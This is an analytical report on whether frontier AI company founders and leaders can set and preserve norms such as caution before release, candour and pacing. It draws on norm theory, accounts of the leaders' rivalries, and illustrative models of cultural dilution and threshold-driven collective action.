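# How Leaders and Founders Shape the Norms of Frontier AI Companies

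## Norms, founders and the companies in question

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Small groups founded all five, and a founder still runs each one. Some writers on AI safety conclude that these founders' habits and relationships with one another strongly influence how the companies build AI. On this view, persuading the founders would work faster than regulation.

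That conclusion depends on whether a few leaders can change the norms of a company that already has thousands of staff, and on whether the norms of the founding years last as a company grows. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the other, and may even count against it. If founding norms are very durable, a chief executive who wants a different norm ten years later will struggle to introduce it. If a determined leader can change a company's norms within a year, the good habits of the early days depend on the next leader wanting to keep them. It is harder to judge how durable a norm is when the founder never left, because the norm may have lasted either because it is well established or because the founder keeps reinforcing it.

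### What a norm is

A norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they believe that others follow it and that others expect them to. This definition comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* (2006). She calls the first belief, about what others do, an *empirical expectation*, and the second, about what others think one ought to do, a *normative expectation*.

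Her formal version takes a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies to S, and prefers to conform to it if they believe that enough of the population conforms and that enough of the population expects them to conform. Some people also need to believe that others might punish or reward them. Without these beliefs, people no longer prefer to conform, so a norm can exist while nobody follows it, if plenty of people would conform but each doubts that enough others will. People also have different thresholds for "enough", meaning the number or share of others who must act before they will act too.

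Suppose a researcher at a frontier company finds, two days before a launch, that a new model gives dangerous answers to a kind of prompt nobody had tried. Whether the researcher can ask for a delay might depend on several things, only one of which is a norm.

A norm of raising concerns lies in a researcher's beliefs that people in the same position have spoken up before and that colleagues would think less of someone who kept quiet. The company may also have a written policy under which any employee can raise a concern and a committee then decides, but the policy can go unused for years if staff believe the opposite about their colleagues. Habits, contracts and laws also differ from norms. A researcher who reruns the safety tests before every launch, whatever anyone else does, has a habit. Bicchieri's example is brushing her teeth, which she does whether or not she expects others to. A contract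 with a customer may fix the launch date, and a court can enforce it. A law may require the company to test the model before launch, and the state can penalize it if it doesn't.

Bicchieri (2014) points out in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that contracts formally regulate employment, but reputation and the advantages of a good working relationship usually have more influence. The penalties are also informal, such as gossip or blacklisting. She also distinguishes social norms from moral ones by whether people accept others' behaviour as an excuse. "Nobody else pays their dues" is a reasonable defence for not paying, but "all the other soldiers did it" does not excuse an atrocity. By that test, a researcher who holds back a dangerous model only while others hold back is following a social norm, while one who would refuse to release it whatever the rest of the industry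 did is following a moral rule.

People's private beliefs are a poor guide to what their group will do. Bicchieri describes a society in which many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribery, yet bribes are common and tolerated. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group dislike a practice but each takes the others' compliance as a sign that they approve of it. A company could hire only cautious people and still have a norm of haste if each of them took the others' silence for agreement.

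Norms are most useful where they conflict with self-interest. Bicchieri shows how they work there with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Players who care only about their own payoff will defect, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation prefers mutual cooperation most, then mutual defection, then defecting on a cooperator, and lastly cooperating alone. That player does best by matching the other's move. Between two such players, the dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which each wants to cooperate if sure enough that the other will, but it becomes a prisoner's dilemma again as soon as either loses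 that confidence.

An organisation's culture includes its norms, along with the assumptions, values, stories and habits that its members share. Culture as a whole is hard to measure, but a single norm is easier because one can ask people what they think their colleagues do and expect.

### The companies and their founding generations

The five companies differ a good deal in age and legal form.

| Company | Founded | Founders | Leader in 2026 | Legal form |
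|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Sam Altman | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah | Dario Amodei | Public benefit corporation, listed since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Demis Hassabis | Part of Alphabet, a listed company |
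| Meta | 2004, as Facebook | Mark Zuckerberg and fellow students | Mark Zuckerberg | Listed company |
| SpaceXAI | 2023, as xAI | Elon Musk and colleagues | Elon Musk | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 |

Musk helped found two of the five companies, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Quarrels led to some of these moves.

A company's founding generation is its founders and first employees, who were there before its habits settled. All seven of Anthropic's founders still worked there on the day it went public, in jobs ranging from chief executive to head of interpretability research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Prokerala's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) gives the company fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, and Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires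 minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026) gives it around 5,300 on 30 September 2026. More than four in five employees must therefore have arrived within those 21 months, so most of the staff learned second-hand about whatever norms the company had in 2021.

Early employees may also leave. Cameron cites an estimate that the share sale left about 600 of them with holdings above $100 million each, so they can afford to leave. If many do, Anthropic will become a better test of whether founding norms outlast the people who began them.

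The founding generation is harder to identify at Google DeepMind and Meta. DeepMind's founders set up a small London laboratory in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group, which had its own habits. Meta was nine years old when it opened an AI laboratory. A norm at either company might come from the parent firm or from the research group, so anyone who claims that "founding norms" survived there has to specify which.

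A company's legal form matters because it determines who can remove a leader. Anthropic describes its structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Employees other than the founders have their own class of stock, which carries a vote on only a few matters.

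In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads this as leaving the founders in control until enough of them have gone, when the trust takes over. Until then, they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Such an arrangement can keep founders in place long enough to go on renewing a norm, but it cannot supply the beliefs that make up the norm. However the votes for the board go, a researcher worried about a launch still has to guess how close colleagues will take that worry.

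### The norms at stake

Five norms recur in arguments about frontier AI companies. The example of the researcher illustrates one of them, caution before release, which means that staff and leaders expect one another to hold a model back while a serious doubt about it is unresolved.

Candour about risk means telling the public, customers and investors about the dangers of one's own product, even when doing so could hurt the company. It is hard to judge because readers apply different standards. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, describes Anthropic as wanting every investor to know that its product poses existential risks to humanity. Mowshowitz complained that the same filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. Fried compares the filing with ordinary prospectuses, next to which it is startling, while Mowshowitz judges it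 against how large he believes the danger is. Anyone asking whether a norm of candour has weakened needs to choose a standard first.

Restraint towards rivals includes not rushing out a model because a competitor has just announced one. Observers can easily mistake restraint that comes from a contract for a norm. Fried reports that Anthropic's payments to Musk's SpaceX for computing power should reach $3.1 billion a month, under a deal that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If the two companies treat each other gently, they may be doing so because of the payments.

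Freedom to dissent is the expectation that staff can object, inside the company or in public, without losing their standing. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary from early 2025, a venture capitalist argues that AI researchers have more of this freedom than other technology workers because they are so hard to replace. One technologist had told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. According to the commentary, staff at AI companies have used their position to resist military contracts, ask a regulator to investigate their own employer, and bring back a dismissed chief executive by threatening to leave together. The author concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, since leaders control the budgets. The author invests in AI companies and talks to people inside them, so the piece is informed testimony rather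 than a measurement. Still, it raises the possibility that staff set norms for leaders, which discussions of a few leaders tend to leave out.

The last of the five is pacing, the willingness to deliberately slow frontier development so that safety work can keep up. It is also the most clearly conditional. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's October 2026 filing to mean that the company would bring in embedded evaluators unilaterally, but would take the other steps pacing involves only if the whole industry did. This is a conditional preference in Bicchieri's sense, applied to companies instead of individuals.

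Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a population, and the populations for these five norms differ greatly in size. Freedom to dissent depends on thousands of employees. Restraint and pacing depend on what a handful of companies believe about one another, so a few leaders may be nearly the whole population for those norms. Leaders could quite possibly settle a norm among themselves in a month yet fail for years to change one among their own employees.

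### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models show what would happen if people behaved in a stated way, such as how many committed members it would take to change a group's convention, or how fast a company could hire before newcomers displaced its habits. They cannot show that the staff of OpenAI behave that way. Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, because a researcher can plant a few people with a fixed view in a group, or replace its members one at a time, and watch what happens to a convention. But the groups are mostly small and the stakes low, with nobody's career depending on the outcome.

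Research on real companies bears most directly on whether founding norms last. Much of it is about imprinting, the effect that an organisation's founding conditions still have after those conditions have gone. The research is weaker evidence of what leaders can change, because boards tend to appoint a new leader when they already want change, and the leader then gets the credit. There are also historical cases in which a small group set the norms of a whole field, and enough decades have passed to see whether those norms lasted. These cases are prone to selection bias, because groups that tried and failed left less evidence for historians to find.

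The record of the AI companies themselves covers the people and norms this report is about, but it is short and comes largely from interested parties. Because founders are still in charge, it offers little evidence yet of what happens after they leave. The leaders' attempt in 2026 to slow development is relevant to what leaders can change within and between their companies, but it is a single episode and is not over.

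## The argument that a few people decide

The case for trying to persuade the leaders of AI companies has five steps.

1. A few people make the decisive choices at frontier AI companies.
2. These people act on norms and personal trust as well as on incentives.
3. Their staff copy them.
4. They know one another, so a change at one company can pass to the others.
5. Changing a few minds or relationships can therefore change how the companies build AI.

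Different writers have supplied different steps in the argument, and some accept one step but reject another. How much each step matters also depends on the norm. If a chief executive tells staff to hold back a model, the order works as long as they obey it, even if they never come to share the executive's caution. But freedom to dissent depends on copying, because nobody can order employees to believe that their colleagues will back them up.

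### Who makes the decisions

*The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) argues that a small number of corporate leaders and government officials hold power over the future of AI. The American government was doing little to regulate AI at the time, so safety depended largely on how these people handled competition and each other. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) makes the related claim that a small number of private firms are in effect writing a new AI-driven constitution for American life. This claim is about companies, and it could be true even if no individual at those firms had much say, since a company may divide its decisions among committees, managers and investors.

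In a discussion with Thomas Larsen, a fellow AI safety researcher, John Wentworth said that a company's official leaders obviously don't control all the key decisions, though people often assume they do. He said a fairly small group of employees usually controls those decisions, and anyone who wants to influence the company has to find out who those employees are.

A common objection is that investors have more influence than leaders over what these companies do. Training frontier models costs so much that only large technology companies and the biggest investors can pay for it, and they want a return. If a company looked likely to shelve a model worth billions on ethical grounds, its backers would do better to fund a competitor, and the cautious company would fall behind. A leader could then be sincere about safety and still behave much like one who cared only about profit. The usual example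 is OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, Microsoft (OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power) offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and OpenAI reinstated him within a week.

Anthropic's founders have some protection against this. Anthropic's registration statement describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners". These shares generally gain votes only when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. But suppliers don't need votes to put pressure on a company that has promised them money. Mowshowitz reads the same filing as showing $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, about six times as much. The founders can keep their jobs against investors' wishes, but they need a great deal of revenue to meet those commitments, whatever they think about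 safety.

Investors may also mind caution less than the objection assumes. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 after a record offering of $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eleven days later Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and some investors may have bought because of rumours, which had circulated all weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Others may have thought six weeks too short to hurt the company. Still, the rise counts against the crudest version of the objection, that investors punish any leader who slows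 down.

### Personal history and ordinary rivalry

Accounts of the leaders' motives rely heavily on character. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises the journalist Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*, which traces Amodei's worries about catastrophe to the atomic bomb. Amodei has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, helped to start the American bomb project and then fought to restrain the bomb's use. By the same account, Demis Hassabis expected scientists and world leaders to govern the laboratory that built advanced AI, and expected the public to see the technology only after they had solved the big problems. These sketches are second-hand, and are better evidence of how the leaders see themselves than of why their companies act as they do.

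Better evidence comes from a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by *To Vima*. They interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and people close to the leaders. In 2016 Dario Amodei lived in a San Francisco group house with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy concerned with the dangers of AI. Greg Brockman of OpenAI visited often. Brockman argued there that AI's makers should tell all Americans what was coming, while Amodei thought it better to tell the government first about sensitive subjects such as the speed of progress. Amodei joined OpenAI that year. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

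Trust also broke down over more ordinary matters. In 2018 Altman promised Amodei that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. By the end of 2020 Amodei would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and he said he could not work with Brockman. He left with his sister and nearly a dozen others to found Anthropic.

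A sceptic can explain most of this without norms or trust. Senior people quarrel over credit and promotion in every industry, and Hagey and Jin describe plenty of both. Two companies selling the same kind of product would probably be hostile even if their chief executives had never met. But these incentives do not explain why Amodei nearly resigned over a sale that might have made his employer rich, or why the people who now run OpenAI's main rival left when they did. If Amodei and Brockman had been able to work together, there might be one company where there are now two. That is a large effect for a few relationships, but it came from a relationship breaking. It is much less clear that repairing one would matter as much, since neither company would dissolve if the founders made up.

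### Leaders and their staff

VandeHei reports that Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. He evidently wanted to pass on a way of thinking, but the gift doesn't show whether staff adopted it. Goldman cites a case in which a leader's priorities did seem to spread. Jan Leike, who had led an OpenAI team working on how to control far more capable AI, wrote in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Staff might have been copying their leaders or just working on what the company funded.

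Wentworth and Larsen disagreed mainly about whether staff need persuading as well. In *Ways to buy time*, Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen (2022) had urged more alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, to work on delaying dangerous AI instead of on technical problems. Wentworth objected to their choice of audience. He said that someone selling software to hospitals should find out who decides on purchases at each hospital and talk to that person, rather than advertise in medical magazines. He thought that about 80% of the value of outreach lay in identifying who had to make which decision, and that raising concern among random employees was a poor use of effort.

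Larsen agreed that decision-makers came first but thought the indirect route was still worthwhile. He believed OpenAI had about a hundred employees, with only a few steps between an engineer and the leadership, so good ideas would travel upward. Wentworth replied that with so few employees, one might as well talk to all of them. Asked for a concrete case, Larsen imagined a junior employee who is running tests during training and sees a model's intelligence rising far past the human level. The employee stops the run and takes the graph to the leadership, who warn DeepMind, and both companies stop scaling up. This outcome depends on the junior employee being concerned enough to notice and act, but the leaders of the two companies still decide whether to stop scaling up.

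Wentworth doubted that anyone could make a whole company careful. He argued that as a company grows, its incentives come to outweigh what individuals want, and managers have little control over those incentives. Ten people can all judge each other's work, but people in a large company can't, so they get promoted for work whose value is easy to see. An engineer, for example, builds a showy feature instead of fixing an obscure bug. Middle managers learn to control what their superiors see. People who have done well under these incentives resist changing them, and newcomers imitate whoever is around them. Wentworth thought that companies of more than 10 to 100 people very rarely overhaul their culture, even though many would profit from it, and that improvement more often comes when a new institution replaces an old one.

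If that model is right, staff copy their neighbours and the most recently promoted person more than they copy the founder. A leader could then get staff to follow a particular decision without changing the culture. Wentworth's example of an easier aim was a rule against publishing advances in AI capabilities, which is comparatively easy to keep because everyone can see a breach. The harder example was safety tests, because teams whose products must pass them have a reason to build products that pass without being safe. Larsen answered that a company might not need a new culture if everyone knew, and knew that everyone else knew, that certain mistakes could kill them all. Wentworth conceded that widespread awareness would help somewhat.

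The two were talking about a company of about a hundred people, and Anthropic alone now has more than fifty times as many. Some people in the industry have been more hopeful about growth. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* lists disagreements between its author and staff at AI labs, including whether a company can hire lots of people without becoming bloated and hard to steer.

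Staff may also influence leaders, as the Brookings commentary suggests. It notes that top researchers were earning $5 million or more a year. They are close enough to the technology to know which safeguards would work, and have less reason than executives to put the share price above all else. They can influence whom the company hires and share their concerns with recruits who are still enthusiastic about their new employer. The commentary also encourages them to seek a representative on the board or a works council, a body through which employees formally advise management.

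This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to talk only to chief executives, but the evidence for it is mixed. The most dramatic display of staff power, the OpenAI revolt of 2023, left Sam Altman more secure in his job. The commentary also acknowledges that when employees resign in protest, others replace them, often with similar ideas. Leaders can also reassign staff. Nolan reports that Anthropic was transferring more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Staff may be able to veto some things a leader wants, but unlike the leader, they have to act together.

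### How a change could pass between companies

The leaders know one another well, and several of them dislike each other. Goldman describes a memo to Anthropic's staff in early 2026 in which Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies". Altman had accused Anthropic of "doublespeak". At a summit in New Delhi, the two declined to join hands for a group photograph with India's prime minister. VandeHei writes that Amodei believes he must build the most powerful AI before reckless people do, but finds it unclear whether "the reckless" means China or Altman. A shared past that includes a decade of grievances may make it harder for leaders to persuade one another than if they were strangers.

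Hostility has not ended all cooperation. Goldman notes that both companies have signed voluntary safety commitments and have at times tested each other's models before release. Practices can also spread between people who never speak. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes competition for staff as the main way this happens. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He calls this process a "Race to the Top".

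Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks it could mislead companies. Candidates who want to look like a good fit for Anthropic may praise a practice they don't much care about, leading the company they reject to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. The resulting norm would rest on a mistaken belief about what others want, though Mowshowitz thinks it would usually be beneficial.

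Amodei has a stake in this account, and he doesn't name the practices that spread this way. The mechanism should work best for things that job candidates value and employers can easily provide. It seems less likely to spread pacing, which might delay the projects that attract researchers and which most companies would adopt only if they expected rivals to do the same. To expect that, leaders need either to trust one another or to have some way of checking what the others are doing.

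### What a changed mind can achieve

The same essay by Amodei gives the broadest reason for trying persuasion. He argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects it, and on whether the developer is willing, or required, to hold it back. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

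Roughly, Mowshowitz accepts that choices change the risk but doubts that good ones would make it small. Mowshowitz agrees that careless builders could make matters much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and says Amodei has to believe otherwise to justify racing towards it. If Mowshowitz is right, persuading a leader to be more careful achieves much less than persuading the leader to stop. Amodei calls stopping infeasible and undesirable. Amodei's claim also doesn't support using persuasion as a substitute for law, because he includes governments among those whose choices matter and uses the claim to introduce proposals for legislation.

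An older piece, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, offers some optimism that argument can change minds. It reports its author's impression that arguing in person has tended to bring people closer to the author's views, and raises the possibility that AI researchers might agree not to develop certain systems until they could be confident the systems were safe. One person's impression is weak evidence that argument works, especially on executives with billions of dollars at stake.

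Successful persuasion can also make things worse. Wentworth and Larsen discussed Elon Musk, one of the first famous people whom advocates convinced that AI might be catastrophic. Musk concluded that the danger lay in too few people having access to the technology, and he helped to fund OpenAI. Many people concerned about AI risk think it plausible that this did more harm than all their other advocacy had done good. Larsen accepted that convincing people of the danger is "a double edged sword", and preferred to concentrate on getting the existing companies to slow down or coordinate. Amodei also became convinced of the risks early and went on to found a company at the frontier, though opinions may differ on whether that did harm.

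But if an advocate persuades a leader to slow down alone, a rival may overtake the company, and its directors may look for a new chief executive. The threat of removal seems weaker at Anthropic, where outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders, than at a company with an ordinary board. The threat from rivals is harder to address. In Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing, Anthropic expects to lose to competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. A company with a lead can use it to slow down, but any part of the lead it uses now will not be available later, when the models are more dangerous. A leader who can get rivals to slow down too avoids this problem, so the last step of the argument depends heavily on whether a change at one company can spread to others.

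### Free choice or some slack

Most of these objections are to the strong claim that leaders can choose freely how their companies build AI. A weaker claim is that leaders have some discretion. Funders, staff and competitors will tolerate a range of policies, and a leader's norms and relationships help determine which ones the company adopts. If leaders had no discretion, it would make no difference who ran these companies.

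The strong claim that a few people decide a company's norms is already difficult to defend. Goldman reports that Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on the safeguards that more capable models require. The company no longer promises to pause development unilaterally merely because it doesn't yet know how to make a model safe. OpenAI removed explicit bans on military uses from its policies in 2024. The two companies' leaders despise each other's judgement, but both relaxed their rules under competition.

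Evidence for slack would come from leaders who face similar pressures and choose differently. The dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 comes closest to such a comparison. Anthropic wanted limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and failed to reach a deal. The Secretary of War said he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI signed its own agreement. Both companies faced pressure from the same customer and responded differently, but their commercial positions also differed. According to the report in To Vima, Anthropic's internal brand strategy presents it as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and a public refusal may have suited that brand.

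A company's sacrifices reveal more if no law or contract requires them and no gain in reputation makes up for them. Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz finds the record more uneven, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure compels it in ways that are not obvious. To judge a choice, an outsider would need to know what the company gave up and what the alternatives were, which companies rarely publish.

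A change of chief executive would be the best test of whether leaders or incentives set a company's rules. If the new leader had the same investors, suppliers and competitors, and the company kept releasing models under the same rules, the incentives had probably been setting them. If the rules changed quickly, the previous leader had been using some discretion that the incentives allowed. The founders have so far stayed in charge too long for that comparison to be possible.

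Observers can also measure how much slack a company has by watching what happens as it holds back for longer. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a six-week delay. A six-month delay might send customers to a competitor, or lead researchers to resign because they want to work on the best models. The amount of slack matters as much as whether it exists, because a few weeks would let a cautious leader finish testing before a launch, but waiting for a rival to agree to slow down too would probably take many months.

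## Models of how norms spread and survive growth

A leader with some slack still needs the staff's cooperation and, to pace development, the cooperation of rivals too. Formal models help show why each is hard to get.

### Hiring and dilution

The best-known simulation of how a culture survives the arrival of new people dates from 1991. Harrison and Carroll later extended it to organisations that grow, shrink or merge in *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2006). The model combines hiring, socialisation (how newcomers take on existing norms) and turnover. Each simulated employee has a score for how fully they have absorbed the culture, and hiring sets newcomers' starting scores. Managers then pull everyone's score towards an official ideal, while co-workers pull it towards the average of those around them. Employees who fit badly are more likely to leave.

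In the 1991 simulations, the average score usually settled at a steady level, even with fast growth or high turnover. Newcomers are easier to influence than longer-serving employees, and departures remove some of the people who fit worst, so a constant flow of people does less damage than one might expect. But the steady level can differ from the founders' level, so a company may end up with a stable culture that its first employees would hardly recognise.

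The simulation has many settings, and a much simpler model shows the main trade-off more clearly. This model is only illustrative, and nobody has fitted it to a real company. Suppose a share *m* of the staff holds some norm, such as raising doubts before a launch. A smaller share *p* of newcomers holds it on arrival, and socialisation closes a fraction *s* of the gap between them and the existing staff. Each year a fraction *q* of the staff leaves at random, and the company grows by a fraction *g*.

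A hypothetical company has 100 staff, 90 of whom hold the norm. It doubles in size and loses 10% of its staff each year, and only 30% of its recruits arrive with the norm. In the first year ten people leave, nine of whom hold the norm, so 81 of the remaining 90 staff hold it. The company hires 110 people to reach 200. If socialisation closes half the gap between recruits and existing staff, 60% of the recruits end up with the norm, which adds 66 holders. Then 147 of the 200 staff, or 73.5%, hold the norm.

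In general, newcomers make up a share *b* = (*q* + *g*)/(1 + *g*) of the staff at the end of each year, and the gap *m* − *p* shrinks each year to 1 − *b*(1 − *s*) times its previous size. Here *b* is 0.55 and the multiplier is 0.725. After four years the company has 1,600 employees, of whom about 66 were there at the start, and 47% hold the norm. That share is 78% if socialisation closes nine-tenths of the gap instead of half. Doubling every year is a plausible assumption, since Anthropic has recently grown faster.

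Socialisation slows the loss but doesn't stop it unless it is perfect. Each intake is slightly less likely to hold the norm than existing staff, and the next intake learns from that lower average. The share holding the norm therefore drifts towards *p*, the rate among recruits. Even the company that closes nine-tenths of the gap falls to 64% after ten years. Selection, which means hiring and keeping people who already share the norm, raises *p* and therefore the level towards which the share drifts.

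| Recruits who arrive with the norm | After four years, half the gap closed | After four years, nine-tenths closed | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 47% | 78% | 30% |
| 60% | 68% | 84% | 60% |
| 80% | 83% | 88% | 80% |

A company that hires carefully and socialises badly does better after four years than one that hires carelessly and socialises well (83% against 78%), and the difference keeps growing. But finding the right people is difficult. The example company has to hire 1,650 people in four years, so a rate of 80% means finding 1,320 who already hold the norm and can also do the job. The founders may know the first hundred personally but are unlikely to know the last thousand, so *p* could well fall as the company grows.

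A founder who stays can change the result. Suppose newcomers learn from the founder's ideal instead of from their colleagues, so that socialisation closes half the distance to full adherence. Recruits who arrive at 30% then reach 65% whatever the rest of the staff do, and the company levels off at about 65% instead of sliding to 30%. This version is closer to the managers' pull in the 1991 simulation. But the level holds only while the founder keeps teaching, and drifts down towards 30% afterwards. The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that the founder reaches 880 recruits in the fourth year as effectively as 110 in the first.

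People don't leave at random, although the illustration assumes they do. The share falls faster if those who care most about a norm resign when the company breaks it, and more slowly if misfits leave. The illustration also omits the possibility that newcomers may convert the old staff, particularly when they outnumber them, and it gives everyone the same influence on everyone else. Carroll and Harrison dropped the assumption of equal influence in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, giving each pair of employees a tie whose strength changed with how alike the two were. In their model, cultures were more stable when influence followed hiring cohorts, the groups of people who joined together.

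A reforming leader may also want dilution. In *Cultural Inertia and Uniformity in Organizations*, Carrillo and Gromb conclude from a different model that old and uniform organisations resist adopting a new culture even when their circumstances change, while growth and mergers destabilise the existing culture. Uniformity has a benefit in their model, because people invest more in ways of working that they expect to last. On this account, a fast-growing frontier company is easy to change, for better or worse, and its founding norms are most fragile during those years.

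### Thresholds and hidden doubts

The growth model counts people who hold a norm, but most of them will act on it only once a certain number of others do. Granovetter called this number a person's threshold, and took it to be the point at which the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks. His model, which he illustrated with riots, shows how people's thresholds combine.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and the two of them bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person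 still breaks a window, but nobody joins. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

In each round of the model, the people who act are those whose thresholds are at or below the share who acted in the previous round. The process stops when that share no longer changes. The outcome therefore depends on how thresholds are distributed, and the average alone is a poor guide to it. Granovetter also tried crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is small, only about six people end up rioting. Once it passes roughly 12.2, nearly all 100 do, though the average is still 25. Macy and Evtushenko, who later re-examined the model, write that Granovetter turned attention from the average level of interest in acting to its distribution.

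The same arithmetic applies to 100 researchers deciding whether to object to a launch. If their thresholds have the gap in Granovetter's second crowd, one person objects, nobody joins, and management could easily conclude that the other 99 are content. If the company made objecting slightly safer, so that every threshold fell by one, all 100 would object. They would also all object if one more person, perhaps a respected senior scientist, spoke up unconditionally. This is the best formal support for the idea that a few people can change a norm quickly, but it depends on the distribution of thresholds, which nobody in the company can see. If everyone else had a threshold of 30, nobody would join the second objector.

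Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Granovetter considered a city whose population has the same evenly spread thresholds as the first crowd, and drew crowds of 100 from it at random. About 37% of the crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. So just over half the crowds produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly. Two AI companies that recruit from the same pool might likewise end up with opposite norms about dissent even if their leaders don't differ.

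Personal ties also affect who joins. If people give a friend's behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's, someone with a threshold of 50% may join when only 48 out of 100 people are acting. Suppose 20 of the 100 are friends, and 15 of those friends have joined. Counting friends double makes the proportion 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. Friendships sometimes help a movement spread, but in Granovetter's simulations they usually broke up the chain reaction in the crowd with evenly spread thresholds, most often leaving a single rioter. A founder whose example counts for as much as that of fifty colleagues could also start or stop a chain reaction.

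Thresholds also make the dilution in the growth model more dangerous. In the company that closes half of its newcomers' gap, the share of staff holding the norm falls over four years from 90% to 74%, 62%, 53% and 47%. If the holders speak up only while at least half their colleagues do, the decline looks gentle for three years, but in the fourth they all stop speaking up, even though nearly half the staff still believe in it.

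Granovetter took people's preferences as given and assumed that everyone can see what everyone else is doing. In a company, people see only what their colleagues choose to show. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) used this kind of concealment to explain why major revolutions have surprised nearly everyone. People who come to dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition looks weak, a behavior he called preference falsification. A government can therefore seem secure until a trivial event makes the opposition look slightly bigger and the government's support collapses. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he applied the idea to the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989. By hiding their views, citizens there had misled even themselves about the chances of a successful uprising.

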